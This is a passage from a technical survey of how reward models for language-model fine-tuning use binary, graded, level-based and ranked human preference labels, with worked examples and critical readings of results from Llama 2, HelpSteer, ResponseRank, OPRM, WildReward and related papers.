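$$\mathbb{E}[Z\mid x,y_1,y_2]=P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$$

They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest described in 1907 in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

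Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. A binary label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If annotators can also report a tie, labeled 0.5, they could report a tie 40% of the time and choose the first response 60% of the time, which also averages 0.8. The loss is linear in the label $Z$, so its expected value is the same under both schemes, and with unlimited data both would lead to the same reward model.

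The two labels differ in noise, with a variance of 0.16 for the binary label and 0.06 for the three-level label. Settling every tie with a fair coin toss would turn the three-level label into the binary one, so the binary label is the three-level label with random error added. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit noise. In their experiments, reward models became more accurate as the labels went from binary to three levels, five levels and the exact probability, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Including a certain share of tied pairs also helped. Human annotators cannot supply exact probabilities, so the comparison shows what ideal labels would achieve.

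The assumption holds only if annotators use the labels in an unusual way. Since 99% of people prefer A to the misspelt copy, the average label for that pair should be 0.99, but annotators who call the typo a slight difference produce an average of about 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Annotators who follow this instruction are predicting how many people would prefer the response. The reward model would learn the same scores from their labels as from binary ones, only faster, and the typo would again outweigh the missing explanation. A developer therefore has to choose between using labels that record popularity to learn the usual score faster and using labels that record the size of the difference to change what the score measures.

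### Margins and weights in practice

Meta's developers collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2, each with one of four labels for strength of preference. They tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that each version of the model ranked correctly, by strength label.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
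|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gain was about half a point overall and was largest on the pairs that were already easiest. The margins also pushed scores towards the extremes, splitting them into two clusters, and larger margins made the split sharper. Meta's developers warned that this might matter for reinforcement learning, since algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

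For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta removed the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew. Liu and colleagues describe how the Llama 3 team still used the labels as a filter, treating "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarding pairs with weaker preferences. This filtering keeps the reward model from learning about preference strength, because the training data has no examples of small differences.

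Wang and colleagues had more success with weights. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a six-point scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three closest ratings, then discarded pairs where those three differed by more than two levels or the average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training, a very small number compared with Meta's datasets. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss and tested each model on the first *RewardBench*.

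The plain loss and the margin both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. Starting from a model that had already learned to predict ratings of single responses raised the scores to 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, respectively. In both cases, the scaled loss scored about one point higher than the plain loss, which gained at least as much from the better starting point. Without that starting point, the scaled loss raised accuracy on difficult chat questions from 80.3 to 83.5 but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9 to 96.0.

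NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for the reward models it trained on HelpSteer3, the successor dataset, in 2025.

### Tests of learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues compared ordinal regression with the older ways of using strength labels. They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested each on *RewardBench* and *RM-Bench*, for a total of twelve comparisons. Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds averaged 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for the scaled loss, 69.1% for the margin and 66.8% for soft labels. Symmetric thresholds beat asymmetric ones in ten of the twelve comparisons.

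The individual results are less tidy. The symmetric version came first in seven comparisons, and the all-threshold loss narrowly won another. The older losses won the remaining four:

| Test | Training data and base model | Best older loss | Symmetric ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench* | HelpSteer2, Mistral | Scaled, 80.0 | 77.9 |
| *RewardBench* | HelpSteer2, Zephyr | Soft label, 80.7 | 76.8 |
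| *RewardBench* | HelpSteer3, Mistral | Scaled, 75.6 | 74.9 |
| *RM-Bench* | HelpSteer3, Mistral | Margin, 62.0 | 60.1 |

The ranking of the older losses isn't consistent either. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six comparisons on *RewardBench* but in only two of six on *RM-Bench*.

Some of this is probably chance, because each result comes from a single random seed. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained a plain reward model of similar size 30 times with different seeds and samples of one dataset. Its score on the first *RewardBench* had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, more than the average lead of ordinal regression over the scaled loss. Afsharrad and colleagues also left plain Bradley–Terry out of the twelve comparisons, so these show which use of strength labels works best but provide little evidence about whether the labels are worth using.

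The paper does include plain Bradley–Terry in its analysis of mistakes. When the plain reward model ranked a *RewardBench* pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.83 points above the better one on average, and about 20 points above in the most extreme cases. For ordinal regression, the average was 0.50 points and the maximum about 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors.

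These are raw differences in score, however, and the paper reports no adjustment for scale. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal reward model's scores small, while nothing similar restrains the plain reward model, whose gaps can keep widening throughout training. Multiplying every score of the plain reward model by 0.13 would produce the same 87% reduction without changing a single ranking. In policy training, a larger KL coefficient would have the same effect as this rescaling. A fair test would divide each reward model's average error by its typical gap on pairs it ranks correctly. Without that, we can't conclude from the 87% figure that ordinal regression is less confident in its mistakes. The number of mistakes doesn't depend on scale, so its fall from 433 to 282 is a real difference between the two reward models, though again from one run of each.

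Afsharrad and colleagues measured how well reward models predict the strength of a preference. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, ordinal regression predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. They also fitted thresholds to finished reward models that they had trained with the older losses. The best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%, which the paper takes as evidence that thresholds have to be learned during training. But according to Wang and colleagues, about 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs have an overall label of zero and another 33% a slight preference. Answering "tie" every time would therefore be exactly right for about 22% of pairs and within one level for 55%. The models trained with the older losses did worse than this constant answer, and the improvement from ordinal regression looks more modest when compared with it. On HelpSteer3, ordinal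 regression did better, with about 55% exact and 85% within one level.

In one noise test, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved labels up or down by one level. Even when they moved every label, the average score on *RewardBench* was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with clean labels. The paper attributes this to thresholds that absorb systematic bias, but a shift that is equally likely to go up or down has little bias to absorb. Labels from annotators who consistently exaggerate would be a different test. The shift also never reverses a preference, because "slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie. If the reward model does equally well without the exact levels, its benchmark accuracy must depend mainly on the direction of each preference and a rough idea of its strength, which the paper doesn't discuss.

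The other test replaced real labels with random ones. The score fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them. The *RM-Bench* score did not fall with a quarter replaced. Without the same tests on other loss functions, these results don't show that ordinal regression handles noise any better than plain training.

### How reliable stated strength is

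The argument so far depends on "slightly better" meaning roughly the same thing from one pair to the next. The annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* agreed only moderately on which response was better and by how much, at 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying ratings and disputed pairs, but discarding disagreements necessarily raises agreement.

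*ResponseRank* asks less of the labels. It uses only their order, and it can restrict comparisons to labels from the same annotator, so it makes no difference if one person says "clearly better" more readily than another. Kaufmann and colleagues sort a small group of pairs from the strongest preference to the weakest and train the reward model so that its gaps follow the same order. For gaps $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$ in that order, the probability of the ranking is

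$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{n}e^{\Delta_i}}.$$

This is the Plackett–Luce model applied to preferences instead of responses. The 1 in the denominator represents an anchor, an imaginary pair that has a gap of zero and is always ranked last. The anchor keeps the other gaps positive. With a single pair, the formula reduces to $\sigma(\Delta_1)$, the Bradley–Terry probability.

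Suppose an annotator clearly prefers A to C and slightly prefers A to B, and the reward gap is currently 1 for both pairs. Plain training would widen both gaps equally, with a gradient of −0.269 on each. When the loss accounts for preference strength, the gradients are −0.578 on the gap between A and C and +0.153 on the gap between A and B, so a training step widens the first gap and narrows the second.

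Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, taking the direction of each preference from a random one of the four annotators. They tried several signals of preference strength and averaged *RewardBench 2* scores over 30 runs.

| Signal of strength | *RewardBench 2* score |
|---|---|
| None (plain Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2% |
| Time the annotator took | 47.2% |
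| Random order | 47.7% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Training with stated strength scored 0.6 points higher than plain training, a difference that is not statistically significant ($p=0.414$). On held-out MultiPref pairs it scored 73.9% against 70.9%, but plain training reached 74.2% when it stopped after two passes over the data instead of three. Still, stated strength scored well above random order, so the labels probably carry some information. The method could use only part of that information, because slight preferences outnumbered clear ones and a third of the pairs had no partner of a different strength from the same annotator, so they were trained with the plain loss.

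Response time did not work as a measure of preference strength in the MultiPref dataset. Quick decisions often indicate strong preferences in psychology experiments, but the MultiPref annotators also had to fill in other ratings and write justifications. Their response times reflected the length of the text far more than agreement among annotators.

Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. It added 3.0 points, and the reward model matched plain training with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four annotations per pair, so the smaller set still required 2.8 times as many annotations as plain training on the full set. The agreement score also gave a clear preference twice the weight of a slight one, so stated strength contributed to the result, even though the result seems to make recording it unnecessary.

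How the reward model used agreement mattered at least as much as the signal itself. As a soft label, agreement added an insignificant 0.5 points. The average opinion of the four annotators, used in the same way, lowered the score by 0.4 points, so extra annotations alone don't explain the improvement. However, ranking in groups of up to five did worse than plain training when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the strengths of half the pairs. Groups of two tolerated much more noise but gained less from clean data.

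They also trained policies on three simulated walking and swimming robots and a driving task, taking preference strength from the true reward. Using strength gave a higher final reward in three of the four tasks, but with five runs each, the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. Even with perfect information about strength, the benefit to the policy was too small or too variable for this experiment to establish.

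Defenders of graded data can reply that the problem is asking annotators to put strength into categories. People tend to be more accurate when they compare two things than when they rate one, and the same may hold for preferences. In DistQ, a 2025 method that Kaufmann and colleagues discuss, annotators don't have to decide what "slightly" means. They see two pairs of responses, choose the pair that is easier to tell apart, and then say which response in that pair they prefer. If people have a consistent scale of value, such answers are in principle enough to recover it, because under fairly mild conditions the order of the differences between items determines everything about the scale except its zero point and unit. Binary preferences can't determine the scale unless many people judge the same pair.

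One drawback is that the annotator must consider four responses to produce one preference and one comparison of strength. Annotators must also judge how hard a choice is, which they may not do well. The typo problem returns too, because a misspelt word can be easy to spot and still hardly matter. Asking which difference matters more would avoid this, but that question is harder to answer.

Ada-Pref, another method that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, needs no extra input from annotators. It learns a separate scaling factor for each pair during training, so that ambiguous pairs end up with small gaps and clear ones with large gaps. The weight therefore adapts to the data, whereas Wang and colleagues set it by hand. But the factors come from the same binary labels as the scores, so they can only reflect how consistent a preference looks across similar pairs. They can't show that a difference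 is small when everyone agrees on which response is better.

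## The case for fixed quality levels

Strength labels, like binary ones, don't show whether both responses are good or both are bad, even when the labels are reliable. A developer who wants to discard every response below a certain standard needs to know this, and quality levels record it directly.

Fixed levels also measure improvements on different prompts with the same scale. Correcting a dangerous medical answer may raise it from bad to good, while polishing a birthday poem may not change its level. Binary data records each improvement as one win.

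### Trade-offs between prompts

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that binary data can lead a developer to the wrong model. Suppose two language models differ on only two prompts. The first model fixes a factual error on one prompt, and the second writes in a better style on the other. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the error and the other cares more about style. Their binary comparisons are identical no matter how many they collect, so an algorithm that uses only comparisons must select the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

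The proof assumes that the developer can't have both improvements. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The loss ended higher than it began on 27 of the 100 held-out pairs they tracked. Either real trade-offs or noisy labels would produce this pattern.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show how large the damage can be. The values below illustrate their construction with a model that can't tell three kinds of query apart and must answer all of them with one strategy.

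| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

Standard RLHF picks X, which wins the most comparisons, although Z has the highest total. Ranking all three strategies on each query wouldn't change this, because Z comes second every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that any algorithm that uses only order will, in some cases, choose a policy that is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the model has learned. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. They prove a similar result for noisy choices that follow a version of the Bradley–Terry model.

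Neither result shows that a developer needs absolute levels. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when

$$r'(x,y)=a\,r(x,y)+b(x),$$

with one positive $a$ for all prompts. The constant $b(x)$ is the one that Bradley–Terry training also leaves open for each prompt. Policy training therefore needs a common unit but no common zero, and strength labels could supply the unit if "significantly better" meant the same amount everywhere. The common zero matters for other purposes, such as rejecting poor responses.

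### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum chose money as the unit. For each pair of chatbot responses, five labelers stated the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They made over 25,000 judgments and estimated that each took 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In one pair, the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, and the improvement was valued at 6.34. In another, a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13.

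With $w$ for the stated amount, the loss is

$$(r_w-r_l-w)^2,$$

which is lowest when the reward gap equals $w$. In their experiments, Whitfill and Slocum used a version of DPO with this loss and compared it with ordinary DPO.

The most direct test involved pairs of models that differed on three prompts. Labelers judged the responses to each prompt and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on willingness to pay favored a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for binary labels. In a larger simulation, a reward model provided exact score gaps and scored the result. Training on the gaps gave a mean score 50% higher than training only on which response scored higher, but no human can provide labels that precise.

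The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human judgments. The first four rows show how often the trained model ranked held-out pairs correctly.

| Measure | Binary labels | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
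| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on willingness to pay did better on substance and worse on style, the trade-off the theory predicts. But both models barely beat chance on all pairs, and the comparison depends heavily on the coefficient $\beta$, which limits drift from the starting model. At $\beta = 0.01$ the accuracies were 50.0% and 65.0%, and at $\beta = 0.25$ both were 34.0%. Training clearly went badly if it left a model wrong on two pairs in three, so this experiment adds little to the three-prompt test.

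### A distribution over ratings

Levels such as good, normal and bad are more familiar to raters than a money scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines such levels with ordinary preference pairs. To score a response with its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), the method prompts a language model to rate the response from 1 to 9. It then takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the nine digits as its next token and rescales them to add up to one. OPRM has no extra layer that outputs a score.

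For a chosen response $c$ and a rejected response $r$, the probability that the chosen one gets the higher rating is

$$P(c\succ r)=\sum_{s}p_c(s)\sum_{t<s}p_r(t).$$

Training minimizes $-\log P$. Afterwards, the score of a response is its average rating, $\sum_s s\,p(s)$.

Suppose there are only three ratings, and take answers A (correct) and C (wrong) from the Moon example.

| Rating | Probability for A | Probability for C |
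|---|---|---|
| 1 (bad) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 (normal) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 (good) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A can beat C with a 2 against a 1, or with a 3 against a 1 or a 2. The probability $P$ that A beats C is $0.3\times0.5+0.5\times(0.5+0.3)=0.55$, so the loss is 0.598. A tie has probability 0.29, and C wins with probability 0.16. The scores are 2.3 for A and 1.7 for C. Moving 0.1 of A's probability from 2 to 3 raises $P$ to 0.58, so training pushes A's ratings up and, by the same logic, C's down.

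But the pair alone doesn't determine what the ratings should be. The loss is zero if A always gets a 3 and C always a 2, and also if A always gets a 2 and C always a 1. With level labels, if a rater has called A good and C bad, only a 3 for A and a 1 for C counts, which has probability $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The loss rises to 1.386 and reaches zero only when A is certain to get a 3 and C a 1.

On the full scale, bad covers ratings 1 to 3, normal 4 to 6 and good 7 to 9, which leaves room to rank two good responses. But when a good response is paired with a bad one, every combination of a rating from 7–9 and one from 1–3 counts equally, so training doesn't push the good response from 7 towards 9. Chen and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of combinations that count from a square to a triangle, so that training again rewards higher ratings for the chosen response. They call this method region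 flooding. Leaving it out lowered scores by 1.0 to 2.9 points on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of questions with checkable answers.

### What the level labels add

Chen and colleagues report accuracy 2.9 to 7.4% above earlier reward models. Much of this gain doesn't come from quality levels, because the earlier models used different base models and training data. Replacing OPRM's loss with Bradley–Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. This drop is the benefit of predicting a distribution, which doesn't require level labels.

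The next table shows the effect of the labels alone, with each cell giving accuracy without them, then with them. The average covers three benchmarks and leaves out the first *RewardBench*, which Chen and colleagues exclude because of known data contamination.

| Parameters | Average without *RewardBench* | PPE Correctness | *RewardBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64.6 → 64.9 | 61.3 → 62.4 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
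| 14 billion | 67.0 → 67.3 | 64.3 → 65.6 | 89.3 → 87.3 |
| 32 billion | 68.5 → 68.9 | 66.1 → 67.3 | 91.3 → 88.9 |
| 72 billion | 67.6 → 68.6 | 64.3 → 66.4 | 89.3 → 89.1 |

The average rises by 0.3 to 1.0 points, but the *RewardBench* score falls at every size. Accuracy on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, also falls at three of the four sizes.

Chen and colleagues blame noisy labels. For general data, GPT-4o scored each response on several qualities, and a formula turned the average into a level. The researchers then checked mathematics and code against known answers and marked wrong responses as bad, but they couldn't check subjective tasks this way. This explanation doesn't fit the *RewardBench* results well. The losses there were in mathematics and code, which make up the reasoning category, and accuracy in that category fell by 5.7 to 11.6 points. Accuracy on difficult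 chat questions rose slightly at all four sizes. Part of the fall might come from an improvement in the reward model, since a better one would ignore the formatting shortcut in the mathematics items, but nobody has tested this.

Human labels had a larger effect. Six experts graded 31,000 role-play dialogues, and the researchers kept a label only if at least two experts agreed on it. Adding these quality levels raised OPRM's average score on a role-play test from 64.3 to 65.4, and from 68.1 to 70.2 when training also included general pairs without levels. In the mixed setting, using the levels only to weight pairs raised a Bradley–Terry model's score from 66.3 to 67.9. However, the test favors training with levels, because most of its metrics measure whether the top response is good or the bottom one bad.

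Training on levels alone gave worse results than training on pairs. A classifier trained to predict the three levels, with its score averaged over them, reached 70.6 across all four benchmarks, while OPRM reached 74.2 from pairs alone and 73.9 from pairs and levels together.

The clearest benefit of fixed quality levels is that a reward model's scores better reflect how good each response is in absolute terms. Experts picked 100 good and 100 bad responses, and OPRM trained without level labels generally scored them on the correct side of 5. With level labels, it scored the good ones between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3. A developer could use such scores to reject poor responses, even if the ranking of responses has hardly improved.

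### Anchor labels and disagreement

Quality levels can also help a reward model represent disagreement. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained to output a mean and a variance belongs to a type called Gaussian. In the standard version, with a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, the probability of preferring the first response is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

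With means of 1 and 0 and both standard deviations at 1, this is $\Phi(0.71)=0.76$. Means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10 give the same answer. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairs therefore can't determine the mean and variance, because multiplying every $r$ and $s$ by the same number, or adding a constant to every $r$, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Both the multiplier and the constant could differ between prompts, so a large $s$ on one prompt needn't mean more disagreement than a small $s$ on another.

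Their solution is to add two yes-or-no labels to each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Together these amount to bad, normal or good. (Here an anchor is a label; some developers also use anchor responses, against which they score a policy's output.) If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of passing the two thresholds, and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

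$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

If the thresholds are at −1 and 1, a response that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, which gives a mean of $r=1$ and a standard deviation of $s=2$. If it passed the low one 98% of the time instead, $z_1$ would be about 2, and the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would fall to about 1. A single threshold would give only one equation for the two unknowns, $r$ and $s$.

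Fang and colleagues trained reward models on datasets with several judgments per pair. They made the anchor labels from the scores of an existing reward model, Skywork, or one of two DeepSeek language models. They marked the lowest quarter as bad and the highest quarter as good. The table shows some of the *RewardBench* results, with a range across the three sources of anchors.

| Training data | Parameters | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
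|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 3 billion | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 billion | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

Using half the anchor labels gave nearly the full benefit. In a best-of-$n$ test with a gold reward model, the anchored models picked better responses than the others, and subtracting a multiple of $s$ from the score improved the picks further. The gold score also held up throughout PPO training with the anchored models, but soon declined with the plain Gaussian model and with Bradley–Terry trained on majority votes.

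The anchors may have helped by letting the models copy a better reward model, rather than by fixing the scale as the theory suggests. Skywork, which supplied anchor labels, scores 93.1% on *RewardBench*, far above the models in the table. Copying can't fully explain the gains, because one 3-billion-parameter model reached 83.8% with anchors from a DeepSeek model that scores only 81.7% itself. But without a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same machine labels, we can't separate the effect of fixing the scale from the effect of extra supervision. The theory also treats each anchor label as a random draw from varied human opinion. A label computed from one machine's score contains no human disagreement, so the learned $s$ may partly reflect how hard that score is to predict.

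### Levels from real conversations

Raters are unnecessary if users reveal their satisfaction as they talk to a chatbot. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took conversations from the public WildChat dataset and used a language model to infer each user's satisfaction with a response from their next message. The four levels it kept are rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After reclassifying some neutral messages as implicit approval and dropping the rest, the researchers had 186,000 graded responses and no paired comparisons.

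The reward model learns the probability that a response exceeds each level. With $y$ for the user's level, from 1 to 4, the score is

$$R=1+P(y>1)+P(y>2)+P(y>3).$$

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. Afsharrad and colleagues apply the same kind of ordinal regression to the gap between two responses, while WildReward applies it to each response separately.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on *RewardBench*, below most of the pair-trained models in the comparison, the best of which scored 95.1%. On the hardest part of *RM-Bench*, where style favors the wrong response, it scored 69.7%, higher than the best of the other models at 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long answers that are wrong.

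They also report that the reward model is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy. The average mismatch was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, a model trained on pairs. However, they converted score gaps into confidences using a logistic curve fitted on half of the benchmark. The result therefore applies to rescaled score gaps within pairs, and a reward model with no common zero could do equally well.

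A better test of absolute levels used 948 responses from different conversations. WildReward separated the responses users liked from the ones they disliked more reliably than the pair-trained models did, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from nearly the same procedure as its training labels.

User satisfaction is a risky way to judge safety. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, a tiny share of the data. Without the corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on prompts that call for refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy on harmless prompts that sound sensitive rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

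In online DPO, the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score. Using WildReward as the reward model raised the policy's average across six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using ArmoRM. Peng and colleagues did not test WildReward in reinforcement learning.

### When raters use the scale differently

The main objection to levels is that one rater may call a response "normal" when another would call it "bad". When one rater compares two responses, the rater's severity cancels because it lowers both equally. It doesn't cancel when a strict rater grades one response and a lenient rater grades the other, and the reward model may learn the wrong order. If the same rater grades every response to a prompt, severity mostly shifts the constant $b(x)$, which policy training ignores. Differences in how widely raters spread their grades are more serious, because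 they change how large a difference in quality one level represents.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) analyzed ratings of hate speech with Rasch measurement theory, which separates a rater's severity from the properties of the thing rated. It found that language models differ systematically from people in severity and in how they use the rating scale. A single language model judge applies one scale throughout, but it may put the boundary between normal and bad in a different place than people would.

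Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. This gives every labeler's amounts the same spread, which is right only if the labelers saw improvements of similar importance on average. No two labelers judged the same training pair, so we can't tell from the data whether the adjustment worked. On a small separate set, agreement between labelers was about 67%.

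The other papers offer only indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues moved the boundaries between OPRM's levels and found almost no change in overall accuracy (73.8 instead of 73.9), but they moved them for every response at once. In a simulation, Fang and colleagues randomly changed up to 40% of the anchor labels, and the anchored model still beat the plain Gaussian one. Random errors like these tend to average out, unlike a strict rater's errors, which all go in the same direction.

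The problem is especially clear in WildReward, because every user has a different threshold for complaining. Drawing the same amount of data from ten times as many users produced a better reward model, perhaps because individual habits average out. But when Peng and colleagues prepared the 948 test cases, they removed complaints they judged to be matters of personal preference, which excluded many of the cases in which users' standards differ. When a user's message was unclear, the language model that assigned the levels could also rate the response's quality itself, so some of the apparent consistency may come from that model rather than from users. Developers can avoid raters by assigning a level according to how they produced a response, but the label is then accurate only if the procedure reliably produces the intended quality.

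## The case for ranking whole lists

A strict annotator and a lenient one can score the same responses differently but still put them in the same order, so rankings avoid one of the main weaknesses of fixed quality levels. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes rankings as richer than pairs but more burdensome for annotators. A developer can train on a ranking with a loss for the whole list, or split the list into pairs, which statisticians call rank-breaking, and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair.

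### A ranking as repeated choice

The loss for a whole list comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response on the list, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one response remains. In each round, the chance of picking a response is its strength, $e^{r}$, divided by the total strength of the responses still available. For $K$ responses with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, listed from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is the product of these chances:

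$$P=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}$$

The loss is $-\log P$. With two responses, there is only one round and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Suppose a reward model scores the three answers about the Moon 2 for A (correct), 1 for B (vague) and 0 for C (wrong), and an annotator ranks them in that order. The chance of picking A first is $e^2/(e^2+e+1)=0.665$. The chance of then picking B over C is $e/(e+1)=0.731$. The ranking therefore has probability 0.486, and the loss is 0.721.

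Rank-breaking adds up the losses for A over B (0.313), B over C (0.313) and A over C (0.127), which gives 0.753. This corresponds to a probability of 0.471, slightly lower than before, because rank-breaking treats the three outcomes as independent. It therefore assigns 12.7% of the probability to cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can contain.

The two losses also have different gradients. A negative gradient means that the next training step raises the score.

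| Response | Whole-ranking loss | Three separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.335 | −0.388 |
| B | −0.024 | 0 |
| C | +0.359 | +0.388 |

In the whole-ranking loss, the gradient on a response is the sum of its chances of winning each round it entered, minus 1 if it won a round. For B, this is $0.245+0.731-1$. With separate pairs, the gradients from B's win over C and its defeat by A cancel because the two gaps are equal.

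The contrast grows with the length of the list. If nine responses all have the same score, a loss on separate pairs pushes the first one up and the last one down equally hard. The whole-ranking loss pushes the last one down about twice as hard as it pushes the first one up (1.83 against 0.89), because the annotator passed over the last response in every round.

### Order without size

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) argue that rankings also reveal how strong preferences are. If A beats B and B beats C, they argue, the preference for A over C must be stronger than the preference for A over B. That is correct, since the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. But the ranking doesn't show whether B is closer to A or to C.

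A ranking omits the size of the gaps between responses, and the loss doesn't recover it. As with Bradley–Terry, the scores have no fixed zero, and widening the gaps between correctly ordered scores keeps lowering the loss. Doubling scores of 2, 1 and 0 lowers it from 0.721 to 0.270, whatever the true gaps are. Under Plackett–Luce, the chance that A ranks above B is $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$ no matter what else is on the list. A reward model can therefore learn the size of that gap only from how often annotators disagree, as it does with pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues get direct evidence about gap size only because they rank comparisons instead of responses.

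Rankings can still improve the gaps indirectly, by supplying comparisons that a dataset of separate pairs happens to lack. In the earlier example, 99 of 100 annotators preferred A to a copy with one misspelt word, and 73 preferred A to B. Now let the same annotators rank all three responses:

- 72 choose A, then the misspelt copy, then B.
- 27 choose B, then A, then the misspelt copy.
- 1 chooses the misspelt copy, then A, then B.

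The first two percentages haven't changed, but the rankings also show that the misspelt copy beats B 73% of the time. Fitting scores to each dataset gives the following gaps.

| Data and loss | A over the misspelt copy | A over the vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| The two original pairs | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Rankings, split into pairs | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Rankings, whole | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With rankings, the reward model penalizes the missing explanation more than the typo under either loss. This benefit comes from the extra comparison, so a developer could also get it by collecting that comparison as a separate pair. But the fit is poor. The scores from the split rankings imply that A beats its misspelt copy 84% of the time and beats B 88% of the time, while the annotators' figures were 99% and 73%.

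### Near-copies

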